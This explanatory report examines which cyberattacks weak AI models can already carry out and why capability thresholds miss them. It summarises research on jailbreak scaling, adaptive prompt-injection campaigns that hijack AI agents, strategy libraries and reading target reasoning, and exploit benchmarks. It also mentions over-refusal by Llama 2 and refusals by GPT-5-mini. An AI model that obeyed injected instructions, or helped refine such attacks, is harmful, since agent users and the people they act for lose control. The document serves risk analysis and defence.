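# Attacks that weak AI models can already carry out, and what capability thresholds miss

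## What is a saturated attack, and what is a capability threshold?

AI models can help people attack computers, other people and other AI systems, but how much the quality of the model matters varies greatly from one attack to the next. A free, downloadable model small enough to run on a laptop can write a good enough email, supposedly from a parcel company, to get the reader to log in on a fake page. In the spring of 2026, few models could write working code that takes over a modern web browser through a flaw its makers do not know about. In May of that year, Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave models the somewhat easier task of attacking the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with the flaw already identified and the patch supplied. They still judged building such attacks against well-defended software to be "an emerging frontier capability".

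The same month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Holding a model back makes sense when few other models can do what it does, though that number changes quickly. By the autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had far surpassed the level that publicly available models had reached on ExploitBench in May. But holding a model back does nothing to stop the parcel email, because the model that writes it is already on people's laptops.

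### Attackers, targets and kinds of attack

The attacker model, like the laptop model above, is the AI model that an attacker uses to write, search for or carry out an attack. The target is the person, AI system or software under attack. When the target is also an AI system, the experiment involves two models, and it is easy to lose track of which one a score describes. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses versions of Google's Gemini as both attacker and target.

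A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, link the term to "today's most advanced AI", so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. Some writers use the term more broadly; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, also counts the agents and robots that developers build on such models.

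An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The developer cannot monitor or recall these copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this to all their attacker models before starting the experiments in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, so that they would not mistake unwillingness to attack for inability. Some open-weight models, including Kimi K3, are strong by most standards, and many weak models run only on a company's own servers, where the company can switch them off. A model that is weak, open-weight and already good enough for the attack is the difficult case for anyone writing rules.

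Phishing means using deceptive emails, messages or websites to trick people into giving away sensitive data, such as a password. The parcel email is an example. It becomes spear phishing when the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, say by mentioning a parcel the person really ordered.

Prompt injection does something similar to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a mailbox or a browser. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them against its user's wishes. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an online PDF with hidden text that makes an email assistant delete the user's messages. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to get round the model's safety rules. The two share some techniques, but Panfilov and colleagues study only jailbreaking, so their findings apply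 to prompt injection by analogy at best.

A prompt injection can be static or adaptive. A static attack reuses fixed text, so an attacker who copies that text needs no attacker model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to what the target does until something works or the budget runs out. If the attacker model's skill matters at all, it should matter in adaptive attacks, where the model has to work out how to revise the text.

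An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make the software do what the attacker wants. For example, a program that crashes on a strange file has a flaw, and an exploit would turn that crash into control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. An N-day is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet patched. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the patch itself gives attackers "a roadmap to the bug".

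Many steps separate crashing a program from taking it over. Lee and Brumley divide the process into 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty line of code, through crashing the program and reading or writing parts of its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Earlier tests had often counted a crash as success. Two models may score the same on a test that stops at the crash but very differently on one that continues to the takeover. "Hacking" therefore covers too many different steps to be called easy or hard for weak models as a whole.

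### How researchers count success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. If an attacker sends 200 messages and 30 people type in their password, the rate is 15%. Researchers calculate it differently. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in long documents, measures the share of tampered inputs on which the AI system carries out the planted task. Panfilov and colleagues give the attacker up to 25 tries at each case and count a success if any of them works. Kurakin and colleagues also allow repeated tries, but they mostly report the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, which is 100% minus the success rate.

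Retries can hide a difference between attackers. If a weak attacker model succeeds with probability p = 0.2 on each try, a strong one succeeds with p = 0.4, and the tries are independent, then each model's chance of at least one success in 25 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^25. This is about 99.6% for the weak model and very nearly 100% for the strong one. Real tries are not independent, since a target that has seen through one message will often see through the next, so the gap closes more slowly. Whether the 25-try figure is misleading depends on how many tries a real attacker gets. An attacker who can retry unnoticed against an email assistant all night loses little by using the weak model, but one who gets a single try before a security team notices would succeed half as often with it.

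A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. LongPIBench includes a condition with no attack, because an AI reviewer may recommend a paper even when it contains no hidden instruction to do so. An attack with a success rate slightly above zero may therefore have had no effect.

### Two flat stretches

An attack is saturated when switching to a more capable attacker model barely raises the success rate against a particular target. Attacker capability can be measured, for instance, by a model's score on a broad academic exam. On a graph that plots the success rate as attacker capability increases, the curve rises if better models make better attackers and is nearly flat where the attack is saturated.

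The curve can be flat near the top, where every attacker from small models to frontier ones succeeds and a better model has little left to gain, and near the bottom, where even the best model tried so far fails. Any climb lies in between (Panfilov and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve of this sort to each of their targets). The top can be below 100%. If a third of a company's staff never open mail from strangers, the curve levels off at 67%, however well a model writes the email.

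Where the success rate is flat at the top, anyone with the cheapest model can do the damage today, while nobody can yet where it is flat at the bottom. The flat bottom is the less secure finding because it covers only the attackers tested so far, and the next model may start to succeed. At the top, a better model has little room to raise the success rate, but it might still make the attack faster or cheaper, or let one person run a thousand attacks at once. A success rate per attempt doesn't measure those changes.

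An attack is saturated only with respect to a particular target. The parcel email may work on a customer who logs in with just a password. However capable the model that wrote it, the same email and its fake page fail against an employee whose login needs a physical key that works only on the real website. N-days are a clearer example, since an exploit that takes over an unpatched machine does nothing to the patched one next to it. Kurakin and colleagues set four attacker models of rising capability against each of seven target models, which yields seven curves that may differ in shape. A claim that phishing is saturated can therefore apply only to certain people, behind certain filters, at a certain time. Better defenses may also turn the flat top of a curve back into a slope, so that the attacker's model matters again.

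The word "saturated" can mislead, because security researchers often use it for the bottom of the curve, where attacks fail. Kurakin and colleagues write that static prompt injections "were saturated" by mid-2025, meaning that they "no longer succeeded" on the frontier models of the time. The usage comes from benchmarks, which are called saturated when models score so close to full marks that the scores no longer distinguish them. In a test of resistance to prompt injection, the target model is the one being scored, so full marks means that every attack failed. Panfilov and colleagues likewise use the word for the low end of their curve, where the target is far more capable than the attacker.

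A "saturated attack" in one paper may thus be an attack that readily succeeds, while a "saturated test" in another may be one where the defence blocks the attacks tried. Even then, the defence may be weak, because adaptive attacks can succeed where static ones fail. Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker for this reason. Since the subject here is what weak models can already do, "saturated attack" without further qualification refers to the flat top of the curve.

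### What a threshold compares

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or cost from using a model, compared with a stated baseline. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with a model to people who have only the baseline, such as the internet without AI. The same model can have different uplifts over different baselines. If 10 in 100 recipients fall for a message copied from a website and 15 in 100 fall for one written with a new model, the new model's uplift over the website is five percentage points. If last year's free model also achieves 15 in 100, the new model's uplift over that model is zero.

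A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra tests, safeguards or limits on release. The leading developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a typical threshold for cyberattacks is the point at which a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A compute threshold is a cruder measure, based on the amount of computation used to train the model. Computation is much easier to measure than ability, but the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful abilities.

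Developers normally apply a capability threshold to a new model, and many ask what the model adds to what attackers already have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves the frameworks mainly for cases where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is reasonable, because if a new model writes parcel emails no better than old ones do, keeping it off the market protects nobody, since the attacker will use an old one.

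But a comparison with existing models measures the slope of the curve and not its height. A developer would find "no uplift over last year's model" both on the flat bottom, where nobody can carry out the attack, and on the flat top, where everybody can. The baseline can also rise with each new model. Suppose a rule applies only when a new model raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points over its predecessor. Four successive models that each add eight points would raise the rate from 10% to 42% without triggering the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with people working without AI, can gradually make intolerable risks look normal.

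Thresholds that developers and regulators apply to the newest model can miss harm that older models already make possible. The parcel email would not trip such a threshold, because the new model adds nothing to it and the models that can write it are already released.

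## Why would an attack stop improving when the attacker's model improves?

An old model writes the parcel email about as well as a new one because the email doesn't have to be very good. The reader only needs to believe it for a few seconds, and is probably on a phone and expecting a parcel. Attacks can stop improving for other reasons too. An attacker may get so many tries that skill on each one hardly matters, may be stuck at a later step where the model is no help, or may have copied the whole attack from somebody else. A criminal may even pass up an improvement that would fool more people but make less money.

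### The target is weak

The jailbreaking study by Panfilov and colleagues shows how much an attack's success depends on the target. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 target models. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The researchers drew on four published attack methods and, where they ran several on a pair, kept the best score. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law, on which random guessing scores about 0.11. The attacker models scored between 0.15 and 0.62.

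Against a single target, success usually followed an S-shaped curve as the attacker model's exam score rose. The steep part of the curve came at a different score for each target, so as an attacker model improves, it gains little against the targets it already beats but starts to beat new ones. Averaging these curves over all targets smooths them out, which is why average success rose almost in a straight line with the exam score. A better model can therefore be a better attacker on average while adding nothing against the weakest targets.

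To forecast how future models will fare, Panfilov and colleagues condensed the separate curves into a median one:

success rate = σ(1.73δ − 0.79)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and δ is the attacker's ability minus the target's, both measured in log-odds. A score s has log-odds of ln(s/(1 − s)). Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

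Take an attacker model at 0.80 and a target at 0.60. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so δ is 0.98, and the formula gives σ(0.91), or about 71%. The same calculation for four attackers and two targets gives these success rates:

| Attacker model's score | Target at 0.60 | Target at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 62% |

Moving from an attacker model at 0.90 to one at 0.95 adds 6 percentage points against the weaker target and 31 against the stronger one. Anyone who tested both attacker models only on the weaker target would conclude that the attack was nearly saturated.

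Every row but the first is an extrapolation, because the strongest attacker model in the study scored 0.62. Most of the gaps in the table are within the range the researchers tested, since they also ran their best attackers against very weak targets, but the calculation assumes that a given gap has the same effect at higher scores.

The height of the median curve is also doubtful. It gives an attacker a 31% success rate against a target of equal ability. In the researchers' separate fits for each target, the rate at equal ability ranges from about 2% for Llama-2-7B to about 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. When four outliers are excluded, only one of the 23 remaining targets is below 31%, and their median is about 77%. The table is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the success rate against any particular model, and it probably understates that rate for most of the models in the study.

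The four outliers, the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, are early Meta models that were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores suggest. Llama-2-7B scores only about 0.21, and on the median curve the study's strongest attacker would succeed against it about 91% of the time. The model's own curve, which fits the data poorly, gives about 12%. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the gap. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained Llama-3-8B on examples of attacks. Later Llama models follow the general trend. So a generally weak model can still be hard to attack if its developer puts enough work into defending it or accepts enough needless refusals.

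When a company replaces a model that scores 0.60 on the exam with one that scores 0.90, the success rate of an attacker model that scores 0.80 falls from 71% to 10% on the median curve. New attack methods raise the success rate, and in this study the stronger methods still worked at score gaps where the weaker ones failed. The formula doesn't apply to phishing, because the people who open the emails have no exam score. For prompt injection, the comparison of attacker models by Kurakin and colleagues is better evidence.

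### The attacker can keep trying

Retries can make up for even a very low chance of success per try. If an attack works on 2% of tries, the chance that it works at least once in 150 independent tries is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. A model that doubled the rate to 4% would raise that chance to 99.8%.

The better model does need fewer tries. It takes 74 to reach a 95% chance of success, while the weaker model takes 149. When the chance of success per try, p, is small, the number needed is roughly 3/p, so halving p roughly doubles the number of tries. If the weaker model also costs a tenth as much to run, the attacker saves money by using it.

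Panfilov and colleagues saw something like this when they kept the attacker model fixed and varied the ability of the judge, a model that grades the target's replies. Better judges were better at picking out the most promising of the attacker's messages, so the top-ranked message succeeded more often. The success rate over all 25 messages barely moved, because an attack with 25 tries doesn't depend on picking out the best message.

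Real tries are not independent, though, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose each try succeeds 4% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is still 2% per try, but after 150 tries on each target the attacker has broken into just under 50% of them, and another thousand tries would hardly help.

The chance p that a single try succeeds varies by degrees across real cases. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the overall failure rate after k tries as the average of (1 − p)^k over all cases. After many tries, nearly all the remaining failures come from the cases with the smallest p. When some cases are almost perfectly safe, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of tries, k^(−ν). With ν = 0.5, for example, halving the failure rate takes four times as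 many tries. If every try instead had an independent 2% chance of success, the failure rate would halve about every 34 tries.

Halder and colleagues also sampled real models repeatedly with harmful requests, with and without added text meant to break down the model's refusals. They call this text prompt injection, but in the terms used here it is jailbreaking. Without it, failures fell slowly with more samples, as the power law predicts. Against the small model Llama-3.2-3B, a strong attack made failures fall much faster, because even the most resistant requests now had some chance of getting through. Against a stronger OpenAI model, failures still fell slowly under attack.

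Repetition can therefore replace skill only when the weak model sometimes succeeds. When its chance of success is practically zero, a better model may succeed where no number of retries would. Tries can also fail together for reasons outside the model. If an attacker sends the parcel email to 150 employees of one company and the company's mail filter recognises the first message, the filter will probably stop the other 149 too.

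### Another step holds the attack back

Most attacks need several things to go right. Suppose a bank customer believes a phishing email with probability 0.95, the stolen password gets the thief past the bank's other checks with probability 0.2, and the thief moves the money beyond the bank's reach with probability 0.1. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019. A model that wrote an email every customer believed would raise this to 0.020. Doubling the chance of moving the money beyond the bank's reach would raise it to 0.038.

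Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, describes a real bottleneck of this sort in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs a "money mule", often someone who doesn't realise the money is stolen, to accept it and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them. Stealing passwords is easy by comparison, and Herley thinks the shortage of mules explains reports that stolen logins sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. A gang that already has more passwords than its mules can use gains nothing from a better phishing email.

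A study that counted stolen passwords would correctly show that the better email stole more of them, but it would miss that the gang made no more money. Conversely, a study that counts only completed thefts may show no difference between two models even when one is much better at the step it was used for.

The bottleneck argument is weakest when a model improves at several steps at once. If a new model leaves the first step at 0.95 but raises the second from 0.2 to 0.4 and the third from 0.1 to 0.3, the product rises from 0.019 to 0.114, a sixfold increase. This matters most for computer hacking, where one model may work through every stage from finding the flaw to taking over the machine. Bottlenecks can also disappear without any help from AI. When criminals take ransoms in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment.

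A new model may also have improved at something the attack doesn't need. In the jailbreaking study by Panfilov and colleagues, attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker model's exam scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with its scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that a good attacker model draws on the skills people use to manipulate each other. This is only a correlation, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. But if the researchers are right, a new model that improved mostly in mathematics will help jailbreakers less than its overall score suggests.

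### Attackers copy what works

Finding an attack may take a very capable model or person, but using it afterwards often doesn't. A static prompt injection is the extreme case. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) treat copying as a normal part of cybercrime, writing that an attack that makes a profit is "repeated over and over (and copied by others)". Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market where members can buy attack technology and services instead of developing their own.

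A comparison of models can give different results depending on whether the models have an existing attack to copy. A strong model may succeed where a weak one fails if researchers ask each to invent an attack from scratch, but the two may do equally well if both are given an attack that worked last month. Both results are correct, but the second test is closer to the situation of a criminal who can look up existing attacks online.

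Jailbreaking offers some evidence that good ideas spread. Panfilov and colleagues point to strategies that people discovered and automated methods had missed, which then worked well on many different models. In their own experiments, most of the attack methods also gave every attacker model instructions with human-written examples to copy. Stronger attackers still did better than weaker ones with the same instructions. Such instructions help a weak model, but they don't always make up for the difference in ability when the attack has to adapt to the target's replies.

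Copied attacks also become less effective over time, as static prompt injections had against frontier models by mid-2025. Herley notes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders as well as imitators. Attacker models that researchers have trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer targets. When defenders block a popular attack, someone has to find a new one, and the quality of the model may then matter again. How long a copied attack stays useful depends mostly on how quickly the targets change, so a company that never updates its software is exposed to every exploit published for it.

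Imitators also reduce each other's earnings. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same pool of victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. The loss is greater when suitable victims are rare. A hundred people sending the same good phishing email don't make a hundred times the money, although the public receives a hundred times as many emails.

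### A better attack may not pay

A common scam email offers a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria to anyone who helps to move it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers keep using a story that so many people recognise. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could surely have named a different country.

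Herley's answer is that the story puts off the wrong people. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and a person who gets suspicious halfway through has wasted the scammer's time. A ridiculous email ensures that hardly anyone replies except those gullible enough to pay. In Herley's model, the expected profit from a population of N people is

N × (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)

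where d is the share of people who would pay in the end, G is the net gain from each of them, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. The scammer pursues a share tp of the people who would pay and a share fp of those who wouldn't. When d is tiny, 1 − d is close to 1, and even a small fp can swallow the profit.

Suppose a scammer makes $2,000 from each victim, and each correspondence with someone who never pays costs $20. A crude email draws replies from 10 people who will pay and 100 who won't, for a profit of $18,000. A better model writes a more believable email, which draws replies from 15 who will pay and 2,000 who won't, for a loss of $10,000. The second email gets more replies and more victims, but a scammer who wants to make money would send the first.

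Herley reached this conclusion from his model and did not test one wording against another. A duller explanation also fits the evidence, which is that the Nigerian story is an old script anyone can copy for free. Either way, the argument depends on the cost of answering replies, which a cheap chatbot reduces. If a chatbot can handle the correspondence for 20 cents instead of $20, the crude email earns $19,980 and the believable one earns $29,600. The better-written email is then more profitable again, and the chatbot answering the replies need not be a frontier model.

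Finding the right people to target is hard. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker ranks a real prospect above a hopeless one nine times out of ten, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. When one person in ten is a real prospect, the most profitable strategy goes after 82% of the real prospects. When one in a hundred is, it goes after only 34%, because finding the rest would cost more than they are worth. Making prospects ten times rarer therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. A model that writes better emails would not change this unless it was also better at picking out prospects.

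Florêncio and Herley use a similar argument to explain why the internet isn't in a worse state. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. The usual assumption that an attacker will find everyone's weakest point makes sense for one attacker with one victim, but it can't hold for two billion users because there are too few attackers to search for each user's weakest point. Someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across all targets, including those on whom the attack fails and those whose bank stops the theft.

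Their best-known example is the password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each name costs $1 to find and that one account in a hundred then yields $50. The attacker spends $1 million to steal $500,000. If a cheap model can find each name on social media for 10 cents, the same attack makes a profit of $400,000. The success rate per person is 1% in both cases, so a graph of success rate against model capability would be flat.

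Targeted attacks have long been rare because they require work on each victim. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take about the same effort however many people are attacked from those that take some effort for every person. Attackers of the second kind reach far fewer people, so they must find victims who are visibly worth more than average. Herley's later article on scale reasonably put spear phishing in this second group, because at the time a person had to research each recipient.

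Cheap labour can also make neglected software worth attacking. The blog post *Failure got cheap* describes a simple economic model, published by Carlini and colleagues in May 2025, in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If that cost collapses, attackers no longer need a program with millions of users to make a profit, and thousands of niche programs that nobody bothered to attack before start to look worthwhile.

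Lower costs also protect an attacker against bad luck. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The money covers 500 attempts, so the attacker has a 60% chance of running out before the first success. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts, and running out before the first success is practically impossible.

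The economic argument doesn't cover attackers who don't want money. Florêncio and Herley leave out people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone determined to get at one particular person. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and then wiped several of Honan's devices. Herley doubts that a thief could have made much money from this. An attacker who would spend those hours anyway has good reason to use a better model if it raises the chance of success, regardless of the average return on such attacks.

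## Do stronger models hijack AI agents more often?

Stronger models hijack AI agents more often, but mostly when the agent is hard to hijack. If an agent readily obeys instructions it finds in web pages and emails, an ordinary attacker model does nearly as well as the best one. The clearest evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in November 2026 tested different attacker models against the same targets with the same method.

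The researchers built 100 artificial scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools to do a job for a user. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to enter a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker, with every number correct. The researchers chose harmless actions like this because they wanted to test whether a model would obey text that doesn't come from its user. A model that refused to steal a password might do so only because it recognised theft.

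The attacker model ran as 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 versions of the text on the target, and after each test it saw a score for how close the target came to taking the planted action. The agents could also read each other's notes and best attempts. In the main comparison, the attacker succeeded in a scenario if any of its first 150 tests worked.

### Weak and strong targets

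Converted into attack success rates, the results of Kurakin and colleagues for three of their seven targets are:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Even the weakest attacker hijacked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in 92 of the 100 scenarios, which left stronger attackers little room to do better. Two other open-weight targets, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were about as easy to hijack. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded more than three times as often as the weakest. Against Gemini 4 Argon, only Argon itself had any real success. The results for GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon resemble the top, middle and bottom of the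 S-shaped curve that Panfilov and colleagues found for jailbreaking.

Almost all of the rise comes from a single model, Argon, though. Averaged over all seven targets, the three Flash attackers succeeded in 58%, 58% and 61% of scenarios, and Argon in 77%. With 100 scenarios, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the small differences between the Flash models mean little. In another set of runs with apparently the same settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash 83% of the time instead of 89%. Because the experiment effectively compares one strong attacker with three weaker ones of about equal skill, it can't settle whether success climbs gradually or jumps.

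Attackers from other companies show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 succeeded in 85% to 91% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in at most 3% against Argon. Kurakin and colleagues think that models that are better at hacking are also better at injection, because Argon is far ahead in both. It scored 87% on ExploitBench, while the other four attackers in this comparison scored between 22% and 54%. Five attackers are too few to establish the link, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well as injection attackers even though they scored 54% and 32% on ExploitBench.

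The researchers also read the attackers' work to see what Argon did differently. Its agents checked the shared rankings more often and so converged on promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at finding wording that the target didn't treat as suspicious.

Argon also succeeded much more often with 320 tests than with 150. Its success rate rose from 69% to 94% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 13% to 34% against another copy of Argon. If later tests had been as likely to work as earlier ones, attacks on Argon would have failed in 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, of scenarios. They failed in 66%, a difference within the margin of error. But there is no sign of the slowdown that Halder and colleagues saw when they repeated harmful requests, perhaps because the attacking agents learn from their failures. The researchers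 reported results for 320 tests only with Argon as the attacker, so we don't know how far the Flash models would catch up with more tests.

### What a weaker attacker can borrow

The teams in these experiments didn't start from nothing. Each received a strategy, which consisted of a short description of an approach and some examples that had worked before. The researchers had collected the strategies by running the same test repeatedly on an older Gemini model. To find out what the collection was worth, they attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without it:

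| Strategies available to the attacker | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 65% |
| A ready-made collection | 27% | 66% |
| A collection that starts empty and grows with each success | 39% | 95% |

The ready-made collection tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger one's, apparently because the stronger model could work out those ideas itself. Written-up knowledge can therefore make up for some of an attacker model's lack of capability. Here it closed less than half of the gap between the two attackers, and the weaker one with the collection still did much worse than Argon without it.

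A growing collection raised both attackers' success rates by 30 percentage points, and Argon ended up succeeding almost every time. Nobody tested the weaker attacker with the collection that Argon had built, which is the experiment that would matter most for real crime. A criminal with an ordinary model who finds a better attacker's methods online would be in that position, and might do considerably better than 39%.

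Being able to read the target's reasoning also helps an attacker. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 0% to 8% against Argon and from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) and earlier work found that small models can also succeed against larger targets if researchers train them specifically to write injections.

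How much a stronger attacker model helps also depends on what the attacker knows about the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as attackers and changed nothing else. It used 80 combinations of a user's task and a harmful action from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. The success rate was the share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

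When the attacker could tailor its text to one known task, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 37% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5 succeeded in 45%. When a single text had to work for many different tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell to 11%, while GPT-5's stayed at 45%. GPT-5's lead as an attacker against Qwen3-4B therefore grew from 8 percentage points to 34. With GPT-5 as the target, tailored text succeeded in 2.8% of runs when GPT-5-mini wrote it and 4.5% when GPT-5 did. For the general text, the rates were 0.4% and 4.7%.

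The general text is often more realistic, since an attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually doesn't know what the next visiting agent's user wants. An attacker who does know has a big advantage. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents click planted buttons and links on copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail. Mentioning the user's task in the planted text raised the success rate by up to nearly six times.

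The fourfold gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 probably overstates their difference in ability, because GPT-5-mini often refused to help. Even after Hofer and colleagues presented the work as a security assessment, about 23% of GPT-5-mini's searches ended in a refusal or an empty text. Attacker models also sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. A criminal would avoid these problems by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

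Someone with GPT-5 could also write a general text once, and anyone else could paste it into their own pages. The researchers left travel tasks out while GPT-5 was developing its general text. On those tasks, the text still worked almost as well as on other tasks against Qwen3-4B, but it failed on all of them against GPT-5. At least for new kinds of task, copying therefore looks like a good substitute for a strong attacker model only against weak agents.

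### How realistic are these attacks?

Even the weakest attacker in the Google experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is a recent commercial model, and none of the attackers was small enough to run on a laptop. The 92% result against GLM-5.3 means an attacker doesn't need the best model available, but a free model from two years ago might do much worse.

Real attacks would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest. The planted actions were harmless, so the target had less reason to refuse them than it would a request to send money to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues correctly argue that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, but an attacker would then have to get the agent to take several of them. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, such as filters for injected text.

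In a smaller experiment with those defences on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly malicious goals and succeeded in six of them within 25 tests. Prompt Siren, an existing open-source attack tool, succeeded in only two. In the artificial scenarios, with the defences off and 150 tests, GLM-5.3 had succeeded against the same target 89% of the time. The two experiments differ in the defences, the goals and the number of tests, so they can't show which of these made the difference.

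With defences outside the model, stronger attackers might hijack GLM-5.3 more often than weaker ones do. The researchers didn't repeat their comparison with such defences on, so their finding that attacker strength made little difference applies only to the model on its own.

The 150 tests are more realistic than they sound, because an attacker can open an account with the same AI assistant, test attacks there, and send the victim only the version that worked. The scores after each failed test would be harder to get, although the assistant's replies would give some of the same information. For these tests, the attacker also has to guess what the victim's agent will be doing when it reads the text.

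### Fixed text and revised text

The gap between copying an injection and revising it is much larger than most gaps between attacker models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 web pages with injections that a working browser agent had come across between September 2025 and September 2026. They disguised the private details on the pages but left the injections unchanged. They then tried a sample of the injections on seven AI agents, with 1,024 tasks for each.

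The injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks when used unchanged, depending on the target. An attacker that could revise each injection and try again, up to 64 attempts in all, succeeded in 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks. Its success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 5, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65%, and was at least 78% against each of the other five targets.

Most of those successes only changed what the agent told its user. Attacks that had to make Claude Sonnet 5 alter something outside the conversation succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with 41% for attacks that had to change an answer. Attacks that required such an alteration succeeded 29% of the time against GPT-5.5 and between 59% and 91% of the time against the other five targets.

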